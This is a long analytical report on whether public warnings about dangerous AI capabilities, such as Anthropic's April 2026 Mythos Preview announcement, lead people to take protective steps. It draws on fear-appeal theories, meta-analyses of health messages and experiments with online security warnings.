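# How public announcements of dangerous AI capabilities affect protective behaviour

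## What a danger announcement asks of people, and theories of how warnings work

A capability announcement is a public statement by an AI developer that one of its models can do something dangerous. The developer usually also says that it is restricting access. AI companies have made such statements repeatedly since April 2026, most often about models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Someone who hears one may take precautions, conclude that precautions are pointless, or decide that the company is exaggerating. Psychologists have studied responses to frightening messages for about seventy years, mostly in health campaigns, and their theories give a first idea of which response to expect and when.

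On April 7, 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". It withheld the details of many unfixed flaws and published only a cryptographic hash of them (a short fingerprint that lets an author prove later what a text contained). Anthropic gave access to the model for defensive work to eleven partner organisations,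 including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

### Four audiences and the steps open to each

Anthropic described a danger to everyone, because the flaws were in "the software that all of us rely on every day", including the systems behind banks, medical records and power grids. It said that AI developers, other software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments all had "essential roles to play", but it named no step for households to take. For the many organisations that run software but don't make it, Anthropic promised to work with leading security bodies on practical recommendations, potentially covering software updates and standards for regulated industries.

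A protective action is a step that lowers the hearer's exposure to the danger, and which steps count depends on who the hearer is. In the table below, a patch is a software update that removes a security flaw, and two-step login means signing in with a second proof of identity besides the password.

| Audience | What Anthropic offered in April 2026 | Protective actions open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers, including volunteers who maintain open-source code | Access to the model for partners; a route for maintainers to apply; $4 million in donations to open-source security | Search their own code for flaws, write patches, deliver them quickly and automatically |
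| Organisations that run software | Access for a few; recommendations to follow | Keep a list of what they run, install patches fast, require two-step login, keep back-ups they have tested |
| Households | Nothing specific | Switch on automatic updates and two-step login, replace phones and routers that no longer receive patches, back up files |
| Governments | An offer to help officials assess and reduce the risks | Patch their own systems, test AI models, set standards for critical industries, issue warnings and advice |

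These steps depend on one another. Nobody can install a patch until a software maker has written it, and updating every device at home helps protect a household but does nothing for the bank's servers or the hospital's records. This limit makes announcements harder to write because, according to the theories below, people's response to a warning depends largely on whether they believe a step they can take will work.

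Governments also issue warnings. On June 23, 2026, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away and called for a whole-of-society response (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). Trade publications offered their own advice. SC Media UK, for example, promised in *More Mythos-like models are coming* to tell organisations what they could do now. A household or a bank may therefore hear about the threat from one source and the remedy from another, or hear only about the threat.

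### Protection motivation theory

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to move people to a recommended action. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how such messages change behaviour. Protection motivation is, in effect, the intention to protect oneself. It depends on two judgements, which Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, call the threat appraisal and the coping appraisal. With the revision of 1983, the parts are these:

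*Threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of carrying on as before*

*Coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − cost of acting*

Severity is how bad the harm seems to the person hearing the warning, and susceptibility is how likely it seems to affect them. Response efficacy is their belief that the recommended step works, and self-efficacy is their belief that they can carry it out.

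For a householder who uses one password everywhere and reads about Mythos, the reward of carrying on is a password that is easy to remember. The cost of acting is an evening spent changing passwords, with some risk of getting locked out of an account. If the householder thinks that criminals target only companies, susceptibility is low and the rewards easily outweigh it. If they do feel at risk, they may believe that two-step login stops thieves but doubt that they could set it up. Response efficacy is then high and self-efficacy low, and the 1983 revision treats the two separately because they can differ in this way. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) tested the enlarged theory on 153 student smokers. The students read invented educational essays that gave different accounts of how likely and how serious the harms of smoking were, how much quitting would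 reduce them, and how well smokers could control the habit.

People might either multiply or add their beliefs about how severe a threat is, how susceptible they are to it and how well the recommended step would work. If they multiply, a zero for any belief removes the motivation to act, so someone who rates severity at 6, susceptibility at 5 and the value of the step at 0 ends with zero. If they add, the same person ends with 11 and may do something anyway. Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, tested this with 89 students by describing a hypothetical danger and varying its unpleasantness, its probability and the efficacy of the response. The students' intentions fit the adding rule and not the multiplying rule, though the sample was small and the danger imaginary. If the adding rule holds, announcements that contain a threat but no advice should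 still do a little good.

Rogers's theory also allows that some people deal with their distress without doing anything about the danger, by distracting themselves, suppressing the feeling or denying the threat. Balla and Hagger call these responses maladaptive coping and note that researchers using the theory have seldom measured them.

### The extended parallel process model

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals fail. Earlier theories could explain why a stronger threat increased compliance in some studies, but not why it backfired in others. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gave a fuller account of the model and a method of measurement.

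According to this theory, a person who hears a warning first judges the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing, however easy the remedy is. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 two US government offices announced that 80 million households should test for it. Tests were simple and cheap, but the public barely responded. People assumed that their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated how dangerous the gas was.

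If the threat seems both serious and likely, the person then judges efficacy. Someone who believes a workable step exists moves into danger control, where they think about the threat and act to reduce it. Someone who sees no such step moves into fear control, where they relieve their fear by refusing to think about the threat, denying it, or getting angry at whoever delivered the message (reactance). Either response is stronger when the perceived threat is greater.

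Witte's "critical point" is where threat overtakes efficacy. Up to that point, a person with moderate confidence in the remedy becomes more willing to act as the threat grows. Beyond it, the threat suddenly looks insurmountable and they give up on the precautions. If Witte is right, a series of increasingly grave announcements with no better advice could first raise the number of people who protect themselves and then lower it.

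According to Witte, when a message does not mention efficacy, people judge it from past experience and prior beliefs. A security professional who read the April announcement had years of patching to draw on. Many householders had memories of badly timed updates and of data breaches at companies they had trusted.

Fear control is also a reason to doubt that reassurance is the solution. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities told their citizens that domestic reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear sites in which 11% of people wanted information on the risk of an accident, about 40% on measures to protect the public in an accident, and another 43% on preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity. Officials had tried to lower the perceived threat, but most people wanted to know what could be done about it.

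### Efficacy minus threat: a worked example

Witte turned the weighing of threat against efficacy into a number, the discriminating value:

*Discriminating value = standardised perceived efficacy − standardised perceived threat*

A positive value predicts danger control, a negative value predicts fear control, and zero is the critical point between them. In her examples, Witte subtracts raw totals without standardising them. Two people in these examples have the same threat ratings but score −15 and +1 because their efficacy ratings differ.

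The same calculation applies to two people who read the Mythos announcement, the security chief of a bank that has access to the model and a well-practised patching team, and a householder who has neither. The ratings are invented. Each belief is measured by two questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Security chief | Householder |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 6 + 6 | 5 + 4 |
| Severity | 7 + 6 | 6 + 6 |
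| **Perceived threat** | **25** | **21** |
| Response efficacy | 7 + 6 | 3 + 2 |
| Self-efficacy | 7 + 7 | 2 + 2 |
| **Perceived efficacy** | **27** | **9** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **+2** | **−12** |

The security chief is the more worried of the two and the one Witte would expect to act. Suppose the householder then reads a clear guide to automatic updates and two-step login, and their efficacy ratings rise to 6, 5, 6 and 6. Perceived efficacy is now 23 and, with perceived threat unchanged, the score is +2. Calming the householder would work much less well. If efficacy stayed at 9, perceived threat would have to fall to 8, close to the scale's minimum of 4, before the score turned positive, and someone that unconcerned has no reason to change their settings.

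Standardising means expressing each total as a distance from the audience's average, in standard deviations. If the audience averages 20 on threat with a standard deviation of 4, and 17 on efficacy with a standard deviation of 5, the security chief scores (27 − 17)/5 − (25 − 20)/4 = 2.0 − 1.25 = +0.75. The householder, before reading the guide, scores −1.6 − 0.25 = −1.85. Standardising makes the two scales comparable, but it also makes the average score in any audience zero, so roughly half the people in most surveys will fall on the fear-control side however confident they all are. If a campaign raised everyone's efficacy by the same amount, no standardised score would change. The score can therefore rank people within one audience, but it cannot show that the audience as a whole has passed the critical point.

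The formula can also mislead when perceived threat is low. Somebody who rates the threat at 5 and efficacy at 24 gets a raw score of +19, which seems to strongly predict action, but by Witte's account a person who sees no threat does nothing. The householders who ignored radon would have had high scores. Anyone using the formula has to check first that people perceived a threat.

Witte tried the score in two pilot studies with students who read a message about preventing AIDS. In the first, with 40 students, those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms and less desire to avoid the subject. In the second, with 146 students, attitudes again differed, but intentions did not differ reliably. Behaviour six weeks later did not differ reliably either, though that comparison included only 59 people. Witte called the results preliminary, and they give only weak support to a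 score meant to predict behaviour.

The score also leaves out the influence of the workplace. Kürtz (2026) argues in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* that these theories mostly view the individual in isolation, while an employee's behaviour also depends on their formal role, the organisation's norms and culture, and their authority to act. The bank's security chief may be sure that a patch works and that the team can install it, but still need permission to take the payment system offline.

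### Three outcomes and how to measure them

Published reactions to the Mythos announcement varied widely. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted the case for restricting the model in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport quoted Friedman's alarm and used the title to question it. A survey that measured only fear would miss most of the differences between these readers.

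The most useful outcome to measure is protective action, and the best evidence of it is a record, such as whether a device runs the patched version a week after the announcement, whether an account has two-step login switched on, or how many days an organisation took to install a given patch. These figures should be compared with figures for the same people before the announcement, or for similar people who did not hear it, since many devices update themselves anyway. Intentions are a poor substitute. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, for instance, relied on agreement with statements such as "I have decided to change my habits", which people can tick without changing anything. Balla and Hagger recommend that researchers replace self-reports of behaviour with other measures wherever they can.

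Fatalism is the belief that harm will come whatever one does. A questionnaire can measure it by asking whether people agree with a statement like "If AI can break into any software, nothing I do will keep my accounts safe". Inaction alone doesn't prove fatalism. Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012) point out in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* that people who do nothing after a warning include some who were unaffected by it and others who are controlling their fear. The first group needs to hear more about the threat, and the second more about the remedy.

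Both theories predict fatalism, or something close to it, when threat is high and efficacy is low. Kürtz describes that state as resignation. But "Nothing I do will help" is almost a definition of low response efficacy, which is supposed to cause the fatalism. If researchers measure both with similar questions, the answers will correlate, but this will reveal little about whether one causes the other. They would have to measure efficacy before the announcement and fatalism after it, or ask about different things, such as whether two-step login works and whether serious harm is now inevitable. The fatalism question also has to concern dangers that the respondent can influence, because a householder can correctly say that they cannot protect the power grid without being fatalistic.

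Distrust means doubting the speaker's competence, honesty or motives. Each needs its own question, because a reader can doubt one without doubting the others. One reader may think that Anthropic tested its model badly, another that it tested the model well but inflated the results, and a third that it told the truth but did so to attract customers. The announcement gave some support to the third view by stating the price participants would pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. Distrust doesn't rule out protective action, since a security chief who resents the publicity can still order the patches installed that evening.

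Neither protection motivation theory nor Witte's score has a term for the speaker. The nearest thing in Witte's work is reactance, which the 1995 pilots measured by asking whether readers felt manipulated. The pilots used separate questions to measure whether readers found the message "overblown" or "exaggerated". Witte also observed that withholding information about a hazard makes people angry, partly because it takes away their power to act. That fits an announcement that withheld details of unfixed flaws, for good reason, and whose readers could not tell which of their own systems were affected. In Witte's account, however, anger at the speaker results from fear without a remedy. Distrust can also come before any fear. A reader who already thinks that AI companies talk up their products will discount the danger, never evaluate the remedy, and do nothing.

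Some data suggest that calling a message exaggerated is a poor indicator of fear. In Witte's second pilot, students with positive scores, who were supposedly in control of the danger, were slightly more inclined to dismiss the message than the others, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Moussaoui and colleagues found a similar pattern in 230 adults, mostly in Mexico, who took a Red Cross course on healthy living. Those with higher perceived efficacy showed more denial, which the researchers measured with statements such as one that the information "has been exaggerated", but the denial scale was not very reliable. Witte suggested that people who are already protecting themselves may see no need for the warning. That could describe many security professionals in April 2026, and it is a reason to ask about trust in the company separately from belief in the message.

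### How well the theories have held up

The main criticism of the extended parallel process model is that its key claims have been poorly tested. By 2012, twenty years after Witte published it, none of its twelve propositions had unequivocal support, and a few had never been explicitly tested. A good test would vary threat and efficacy independently, assign people to the messages at random, and record what they do. *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, a test of the theory on college students and influenza vaccination, reports that as few as six studies in nearly seventy years of research had met all these conditions.

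The main question is how threat and efficacy combine. According to Witte's theory, as Ferrara and colleagues describe it, only messages high in both should change behaviour much, and the other three combinations should do about equally badly. The rival additive view is that threat and efficacy each help a little alone and help most together. Ferrara and colleagues, who include Witte, concede that the additive pattern fitted the pooled data best, but maintain that Witte's also fitted.

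Results on fear itself fit Witte's theory even less well. In a study of COVID-19 vaccination, Roberto and a colleague measured avoidance, reactance and fatalism as signs of fear control. More frightened people showed less of all three, whereas the theory implies they would show more. Perceived efficacy also did not predict fear in that study, which weakens the possible defence that an available vaccine gave people something to do with their fear. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned people to a version of the health course with the threat only or to one of two versions that added advice, and found no significant differences in efficacy, defensive reactions or intentions.

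The individual parts of protection motivation theory have better support than the theory as a whole. Balla and Hagger found that most studies leave out some of its components, rely on correlations and ask people to report their own behaviour. They also describe a study of breast self-examination in which the beliefs specified by the theory predicted intentions less well once the researchers took past behaviour into account. Similarly, people who have always installed software updates may keep installing them for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs about AI.

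Defenders of the theory answer that many apparent failures come from poor measurement. They argue that a study that does not measure efficacy cannot distinguish people who are controlling their fear from people who never felt any, and that averaging the two groups will look like no effect. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (Roberto, Zhou and Lu, 2021) offers them some support. It reports a study that surveyed 164 students twice about social distancing during the pandemic and supported all its hypotheses about danger control. However, danger control is the less disputed half of the theory, and such a survey cannot show what effect a message would have had.

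Moussaoui and colleagues note general agreement, despite the dispute over fear, that telling people how to cope with a threat is beneficial. Researchers still disagree about the effect of a threat with no advice attached, which is what Anthropic gave householders in April 2026. If the effects of threat and efficacy simply add together, the announcement should have made households slightly more careful. If Witte is right, it should have left most of them no safer and pushed some towards avoidance or fatalism. The evidence currently favours the additive view, so the prediction that frightening announcements cause fatalism is still a hypothesis to test on real audiences.

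## What pooled experiments on fear messages show

Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments in which some people receive a frightening message and others receive a milder one or none. Most are too small to show on their own whether a threat without advice helps a little, does nothing or backfires. A meta-analysis converts the results of experiments that meet a stated rule to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can also compare groups of experiments, such as those whose messages did or did not offer reassurance about a remedy.

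To combine experiments, researchers usually convert each result to the effect size d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Suppose people rate their intention to install updates from 1 to 7. If those who saw a warning average 5.5, those who did not average 5.1, and the standard deviation is 1.4, then d is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29. A positive d means the message moved people towards what it recommended, and a negative d means it moved them away.

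### Four meta-analyses

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) tested Witte's 1992 theory against pooled studies of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong fear with a high-efficacy message produced the greatest change in behaviour, while strong fear with a low-efficacy message produced the most defensive responses, such as avoidance and reactance. The defensive responses fit Witte's theory, but they don't show that low-efficacy messages reduce protective action.

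Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blamed the field's inconsistent results on flawed methods and included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

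*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, a neutral one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The team screened 430 papers and kept 127, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect size (d) was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.35. Messages with an efficacy statement averaged 0.43 and those without one averaged 0.21. Both averages were reliably above zero, and the team reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

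Efficacy statements tell people either that a remedy works or that they are capable of carrying it out. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to find out which kind matters. They excluded attitude outcomes and required enough of each message's text to classify it. They kept 84 of 821 papers, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, and the average effect was d = 0.31. Messages stating that the remedy works averaged 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that left this out. Statements about people's capability seemed to add nothing, since messages with them averaged 0.29 and messages without them averaged 0.31.

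The averages of 0.29 and 0.31 are not independent. Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses, and the later one reused more than half of the earlier one's samples and added only 15 comparisons from its own search.

The finding on self-efficacy is also less certain than it looks, since only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy information separately from response-efficacy information. Bigsby and Albarracín list an earlier result that conflicts with it, from Sheeran and colleagues (2014), who pooled attempts to change how people judge a risk. Attempts that raised people's belief in the remedy but not in their own ability had an effect of 0.38, while those that raised both had an effect of 0.98. Sheeran and colleagues sorted studies by what people came to believe, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín sorted them by what the message contained. The two can differ because a message can assure people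 that a step is easy and still leave them feeling unable to take it.

### What an average of 0.29 means in practice

If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.29 means that a randomly chosen person who saw a message has a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. If the message had no effect, the chance would be 50%. The formula is Φ(d/√2), which here is Φ(0.205), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

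Most protective actions are either done or not done, so a percentage of people is more useful than a score. The usual conversion multiplies d by 1.81 to get the logarithm of the odds ratio:

*1.81 × 0.29 = 0.525, and e^0.525 = 1.69*

If 20% of people would switch on two-step login without any message, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.69 gives odds of 0.42, which is a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 30%. The average message would therefore persuade about ten more people in every hundred who saw it.

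For real behaviour, 30% is a high estimate. The average effect (d) was 0.34 in the 145 of 248 samples made up of university students, but only 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population, where the confidence interval reached down to zero. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so the gap could be due to chance, but 0.14 is the more relevant figure for households and would raise 20% to only about 24%. The samples were also about two-thirds female on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that d rose by roughly 0.03 for every additional ten percentage points of women.

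The average also mixes actions with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. Tannenbaum's doctoral dissertation on the same data, *Appealing to Fear* (2015), reports separate effects of 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. By these figures, behaviour changes about as much as intentions. But many of the experiments measured behaviour by asking people whether they had acted, and the interval for behaviour was wide, from 0.13 to 0.42. Bigsby and Albarracín report that in the stricter set of experiments that Peters and colleagues assembled, the overall effect of threat on behaviour was 0.11, which could have been due to chance. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who act from 20% to 23%.

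It is less clear that unpublished failures are a reason to lower the estimate. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that small studies with weak results were missing from their collection. Bigsby and Albarracín corrected for possible publication bias in several ways, and their estimate barely changed.

In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, these messages raised it by one standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The gap was extreme for road safety. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) pooled experiments on threatening messages for drivers and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing the message and feeling afraid, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. But in the 27 driving samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on attitudes,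 intentions and behaviour combined was a d of 0.11, and the true average could have been zero. A poll showing that an AI announcement alarmed people would therefore be poor evidence that they had protected themselves.

### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

In 2018 Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued again against fear appeals, and Moussaoui and colleagues list seven published replies. In one of these, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff (2018) summarises the sceptics as arguing that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers, the audience for many of these campaigns, doubt that they can quit.

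The pooled results differ less than the rhetoric suggests. Peters and colleagues reported that threat had no effect, rather than a harmful one, when efficacy was low. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small benefit (0.21) when the message contained no efficacy statement. Differences in method could explain much of that gap.

The most important difference is in the inclusion rules. Peters and colleagues compared people within the same experiment who had received different combinations of threat and efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly compared experiments whose messages contained efficacy statements with experiments whose messages did not. Those experiments also differed in topic, audience and recommended action, any of which could explain part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.21. The stricter rule is better for testing how threat and efficacy combine, but leaves very little data. An experiment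 needs about 700 people to detect an effect of 0.21 reliably. Samples in the larger collection averaged 110 people. Six studies of that size would include about 660 people, only half of them in the low-efficacy groups, and could easily miss a benefit that small.

The choice of comparison group also matters. If an experiment compares a frightening leaflet containing advice with no leaflet, any benefit of the advice counts as a benefit of fear. Experiments can avoid this by giving both groups the same advice and varying only the threat. Tannenbaum found that experiments that used no message for comparison did not show larger effects than those that used a mildly frightening one. This suggests that the problem did not inflate the overall average much, though it could still have inflated the 0.43 for messages with efficacy statements.

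Restricting the outcome to behaviour probably explains less. If fear changed intentions but not actions, the dissertation's figure for behaviour should have been much lower than its figure for intentions, and it was not. But the behaviour figure combines messages with and without efficacy statements, so it does not directly test the sceptics' claim about people who lack confidence.

A "low efficacy" message may either leave out whether the remedy works or cast doubt on whether it does. One HIV experiment told some participants that a condom could prevent infection and others that they could become infected even while using one. Bigsby and Albarracín separated these cases. Frightening messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive average effect of 0.23, but this came from only 17 comparisons. Messages that told people the recommended action was hard had an average effect of 0.09,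 which was not distinguishable from zero. An AI announcement can unintentionally cast doubt on a remedy. For example, a reader who learns of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD may conclude that installing updates is pointless.

The claim that fear appeals never backfire refers to averages, and individual results varied widely. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that 85% of the variation between samples reflected real differences between the studies. The width of their confidence interval implies that the results had a standard deviation of about 0.52, or about 0.48 after removing chance variation. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.29 with that smaller spread, roughly a quarter of them are below zero. This is a rough calculation, but the average can clearly be positive even if many messages made things slightly worse.

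Clear cases of backfiring were rare. Tannenbaum found significantly negative results in nine of the 154 samples whose messages had no efficacy statement (chance alone would produce about four if the messages had no effect) and in three of the 94 whose messages had one. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The nine samples in the first group all came from individualist countries. Their messages recommended repeated actions, stressed how bad the danger was but not how likely it was to affect the reader, and addressed people who had already started doing what the message recommended. The topics included drunk driving, smoking and illegal downloading.

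A security team in the United States reading another announcement about severe flaws fits that description well. It already installs patches, must keep installing them, and hears mostly about severity. But nine samples are too few to support a prediction. Repeated actions, an emphasis on severity and individualist countries were common throughout the collection, including in experiments where the message worked. Audiences who had already started acting were rarer, and the average effect on them was 0.34, slightly higher than on everyone else.

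Both camps agree that a frightening message works better when people believe in the remedy. Peters and colleagues estimated that efficacy had an effect of 0.71 when threat was high. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.79 in 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information in frightening messages. Some of the comparison groups read that the remedy worked badly, so adding a reassuring paragraph to a message that had none would probably achieve less. Even so, both effects are much larger than the roughly 0.3 for fear itself.

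### Which messages and actions do best

Several of Tannenbaum and colleagues' comparisons correspond to choices an AI company could make. The last column of the table applies the conversion above to a group in which 20% would act without any message. Its figures have the same weaknesses as the 30% figure and are more useful for comparing rows than for forecasting.

| Message or recommended action | Samples | d (95% confidence interval) | Share acting |
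|---|---|---|---|
| Action needed once | 82 | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 35% |
| Action that must be repeated | 166 | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) | 27% |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) | 34% |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 (0.08 to 0.79) | 35% |
| Stresses severity only | 125 | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 27% |
| Stresses neither | 17 | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 24% |

Fear messages recommending something people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, worked about twice as well as those recommending something they must keep doing, such as exercising. This compares different experiments, so the one-time actions may have done better because they were easier or because the topics were different. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggested that researchers look for ways to present repeated actions as single ones. Switching on automatic updates turns a repeated action,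 checking for updates every week, into a single one. Organisations such as hospitals and banks often can't do this, because someone has to test each patch before it goes onto their servers.

Most messages in the collection stressed severity alone, and these had no reliable effect on behaviour (the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42). For messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility, the interval ran from 0.24 to 0.63. The two intervals overlap, so the evidence that adding susceptibility helps is only suggestive. The change in wording can be small. In a Dutch experiment on breast cancer, the low-susceptibility message said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, and the high-susceptibility message added that the reader ran that risk too. Anthropic's April announcement is closer to the low-susceptibility message, since it did not tell readers how likely an attack on their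 own phone or bank account was.

Making a message more frightening seems to have limited value. In 21 samples, researchers had used at least three levels of fear, so high-fear messages could be compared with moderate ones. The average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that beyond a certain point, more fear adds nothing but does no harm. The interval is too wide to establish that, since it also allows a moderate loss or gain. In one of the samples, made up of 59 people who had already had the vaccination in question, the high-fear message did far worse than the moderate one (d = −2.58).

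Averages across groups can also hide how one person responds as their fear changes. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer experiments that follow the same individuals and find that persuasion follows a curve rather than simply rising with fear. There are still too few of these experiments to pool. If the curve holds up, it would give some support to Witte's idea of a critical point, which comparisons between groups have not supported.

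### From health messages to AI announcements

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer, 0.06 for those about the environment, and 0.13 for a mixed group of other topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost the same average for health topics (0.28) as for others (0.31). The two collections overlap heavily, so the disagreement probably comes from which studies each team kept and how it grouped them. Neither analysis provides a usable estimate for computer security, which other researchers have covered in separate meta-analyses.

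These experiments also showed the message to every participant, whereas a company's announcement reaches only those who come across it and read it. If the message raises action from 20% to 30% among readers, but only three in ten people read it, action across the whole population rises to 23%. With the general-population estimate, which raises action to about 24% among readers, the figure for the whole population rises to just over 21%, a change that would be hard to find in any record of what people did.

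People may also have heard the warning many times already. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022) tested this kind of audience during the pandemic. About 370 people read articles that varied in how threatening they were. The more threatening article raised perceived threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and intentions to follow the precautions were virtually identical in the two groups (57.99 and 58.12). That difference in threat is too small to show what real alarm would have done, but it does show how hard it is to frighten people further about a danger that has been in the news for months. Later AI announcements in 2026 faced the same difficulty.

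The fear appeals in these collections gave people an action to take. The messages in Tannenbaum and colleagues' 0.21 group lacked reassurance that the recommended step would work or was feasible, but they still concerned a step, usually a familiar one such as quitting smoking or wearing a seat belt. Anthropic's announcement gave households no step, and many of the flaws had no patch yet. We therefore can't use the 0.21 figure to determine the effect of a warning that recommends no action. It is better evidence about an announcement that tells people to switch on automatic updates without explaining why that helps.

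Finally, Anthropic had built the model it was warning about and had set a price for using it, whereas the speakers in these experiments had rarely created the danger. Many of the messages took the form of public service announcements, and a health agency that warns about smoking, for example, does not make cigarettes. Tannenbaum and colleagues thought that fear appeals might work better from a respected government institution or a close friend than from a corporation with something to gain, but most experiments gave too little detail about the source to test this.

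## Experiments with security warnings and advice

Experiments on computer security resemble the April 2026 announcement more than health campaigns do, because they concern the same protective actions, such as choosing strong passwords, installing protective software and backing up files. Behaviour is also easier to record in them, since a website can log which password someone chooses or whether they log out. Even so, researchers have often asked people what they intend to do instead of recording what they do. The experiments that did record behaviour suggest that advice changes it more than describing the threat does, and that stated intentions greatly overstate a message's effect.

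### Threat against advice in a mock online shop

*Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages* (van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego, 2016), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested security warnings on 5,065 people in Germany, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the UK. Participants bought desktop wallpaper from a mock online shop, and part of their pay depended on how safely they behaved. Each person saw one of ten pop-up messages before shopping and had to close it to continue. The message then stayed at the top of the screen.

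The control message only told people to navigate safely. An advice message added that they could easily reduce the chance of a cyberattack by choosing secure connections, logging out, and using passwords that mixed capitals, numbers and symbols. A threat message instead added that careless users could have their personal data compromised or let a virus onto their computer. Another message combined the threat with the advice. About 500 people per message finished the experiment.

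The researchers recorded four choices. People could wait 60 seconds and type in a 12-character code to connect securely, or connect instantly but insecurely. They could buy a wallpaper for €2 from a vendor whose page showed a security seal, or get the same wallpaper free from a vendor without one. They then made up a password, which the researchers scored from 0 to 6. Finally, they could log out or click through to the next questionnaire.

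| Message | Secure connection | Trusted vendor | Password score | Logged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83% | 52% | 3.03 | 18% |
| Advice | 87% | 63% | 3.44 | 36% |
| Threat | 87% | 67% | 3.08 | 18% |
| Threat and advice | 86% | 68% | 3.51 | 32% |

The advice message reliably improved all four choices and doubled the share of people who logged out, while the threat message reliably improved only the choice of vendor. According to the report's discussion section, the threat message had no effect on any measure, but the results contradict this. Counting the choices each message improved exaggerates the difference between them, because both raised the rate of secure connections to 87%, and the advice result was only just statistically significant while the threat result narrowly missed significance. The large differences were in passwords and logging out.

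The design of the shop may explain why. A frightened shopper could see which vendor was safer because only one had a seal. Nothing on the screen explained what makes a password strong, and the log-out button was in a corner where it was easy to overlook. Fear seems to have helped people choose a safe option when it was clearly marked, but not find one for themselves. A householder reading about Mythos had to find one for themselves.

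Adding the threat to the advice did not reliably improve any of the four choices compared with the advice alone. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego also averaged the choices into an index from 0 to 1. The control group scored 0.51, the threat group 0.56, and both groups that received advice 0.61. Compared with the control group, the effect sizes (d) were roughly 0.24 for the threat alone and 0.43 for the advice, with or without the threat.

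Neither theory of how threat and efficacy combine fits these scores well. If the two effects added together, the combined message should have scored about 0.66. If Witte is right, only the combined message should have helped much. The researchers suggest that the combined message was too long for people to read fully. Witte's theory could also still hold if people shopping on an unfamiliar website already feel at some risk, because the advice message would then have added the efficacy they lacked.

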